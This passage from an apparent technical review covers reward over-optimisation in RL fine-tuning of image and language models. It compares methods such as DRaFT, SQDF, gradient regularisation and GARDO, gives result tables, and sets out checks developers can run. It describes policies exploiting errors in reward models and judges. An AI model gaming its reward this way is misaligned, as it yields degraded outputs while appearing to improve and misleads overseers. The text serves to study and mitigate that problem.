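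Kang and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they plot other measures of quality against the rating as it rises. With DRaFT and ReFL, diversity and the match with the prompt dropped sharply as the aesthetic score rose. DDPO's diversity also collapsed quickly, and at lower scores than with those two methods, the opposite of what we would expect if only the derivative caused the damage. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) takes its sample pictures for both DDPO and DRaFT from the last checkpoint before "significant collapse".

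In another test by Kang and colleagues, each method could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times. PPO used the predictor's scores directly. SEIKO and the team's own method, SQDF, trained a substitute for the predictor and followed the substitute's derivative. All the methods had a KL penalty.

| Method | Follows a derivative? | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
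| PPO | No | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| SEIKO, first version | Yes | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| SEIKO, second version | Yes | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 |
| SQDF, first version | Yes | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

The ImageReward results for PPO and SEIKO varied too much between runs to show which was better, but SQDF was clearly better than both. SQDF backpropagates through one denoising step at a time and gives less weight to the early steps, where its estimate of the finished picture is poor. In a separate test without that weighting, the final aesthetic score was higher, but diversity and the match with the prompt were worse. The way a method used the derivative therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it used one.

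Theory also suggests that the two kinds of gradient differ mainly in speed. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the rating, not on the training method, so both methods would exploit the rating equally if they reached that policy. The two gradients are also equal on average for a generator that adds random noise at each step, so the score-function gradient contains the same harmful directions. In the example with 786,432 colour values, however, each value's effect is so small that sampling noise would hide it for a long time. This noise may delay the subtlest exploitation, but it would also hide subtle improvements.

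The rating rises so fast with DRaFT that a developer who checks the pictures at fixed intervals could miss the point where they start to get worse.

The evidence is weaker for text. The comparison of GRADE with REINFORCE had no second rater, so it can't show how much of GRADE's higher rating came from exploitation.

### Gradient regularisation

Developers can also steer a policy away from sharp ratings without differentiating the rater. Gradient regularisation, as Ackermann and colleagues use it, maximises

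J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected rating, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours regions where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the expected rating.

To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient g, moves a tiny distance ε·g uphill, and computes the gradient g′ there. It then subtracts a multiple of (g′ − g)/ε from the ordinary update. Suppose a model has one parameter, g is 2, ε is 0.01 and g′ is 2.2. The slope is getting steeper, as it would at the foot of a sharp peak. Here (g′ − g)/ε is 20, so a multiplier of 0.05 shrinks the update from 2 to 1. Computing the second gradient adds little time because it reuses the same replies. In one setup, generating the replies took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty increased the time for the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

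The theoretical argument assumes that true quality changes gradually. If two outputs are nearly the same but have very different ratings, at least one rating must then be wrong. Suppose a fraction P of the policy's pairs of outputs are within a distance δ of each other but have ratings more than K apart. If their true ratings can differ by at most Lδ, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true rating by at least

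2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.022. A policy that produces fewer such pairs avoids some of this error. The full argument applies to continuous outputs and fits mathematics less well, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

The table shows true accuracy on the school mathematics problems.

| Training | Judge model as rater | Rule-based verifier as rater |
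|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The three methods ranked in the same order on a half-billion-parameter model trained against the judge, with average accuracies of 20.7%, 24.2% and 41.0% over three runs each. In a run without a penalty, the gradient grew as the model began to exploit the judge. Even with gradient regularisation, training against the judge gave lower accuracy than training against the verifier, so the penalty reduced the harm from a poor rating but did not remove it.

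Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could also make exploitation worse if a rating is wrong over a wide, flat region, though they did not see this happen.

### Penalising only suspicious outputs

GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the pictures whose ratings look least reliable. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch it beats on the rating used in training, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other ratings. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two, the difference is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Penalising roughly the 10% of pictures with the largest differences was enough to prevent most of the exploitation.

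GARDO also resets the reference model periodically and gives more credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results after 600 steps of training on text accuracy.

| Training | Text accuracy (trained against) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
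| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned the task nearly as well as GRPO without a penalty, and its scores on the other measures stayed close to the original model's. It was less successful when He and colleagues trained on a rating for following complex prompts. HPSv3 dropped to 9.27 with GARDO, compared with 6.73 with unpenalised GRPO.

### What developers can check

The easiest way to check for over-optimisation is to score outputs with a second rater that plays no part in training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes measuring over-optimisation by how well gains on one rating carry over to others. If the trained rating keeps rising while the second one falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error that the two raters don't share. Once developers use the second rater to penalise outputs or to choose when to stop training, it is no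 longer independent and they need a third. For instance, GARDO's results on ImageReward are weaker evidence than those on PickScore, because the method used ImageReward scores to help select which pictures to penalise.

Developers can use sharpness as a warning sign even without another rater. For pictures, measuring it takes one derivative and one extra rating per picture. For text, they can track the size of the policy's gradient, which training already computes. A sudden rise is a reason to inspect the outputs, but a low value is little evidence that the rating is right, since a rating can be wrong without being sharp.

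Developers can test the rating more directly by asking people to compare outputs from an earlier and a later version of the policy, then checking their choices against the reward model's predictions. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the later version 75% of the time, but they prefer it in only half of 200 pairs. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so chance would not explain the gap. The comparisons need to use the current policy's outputs, because Han and colleagues' critic was accurate on the original policy's answers but failed once the policy changed.
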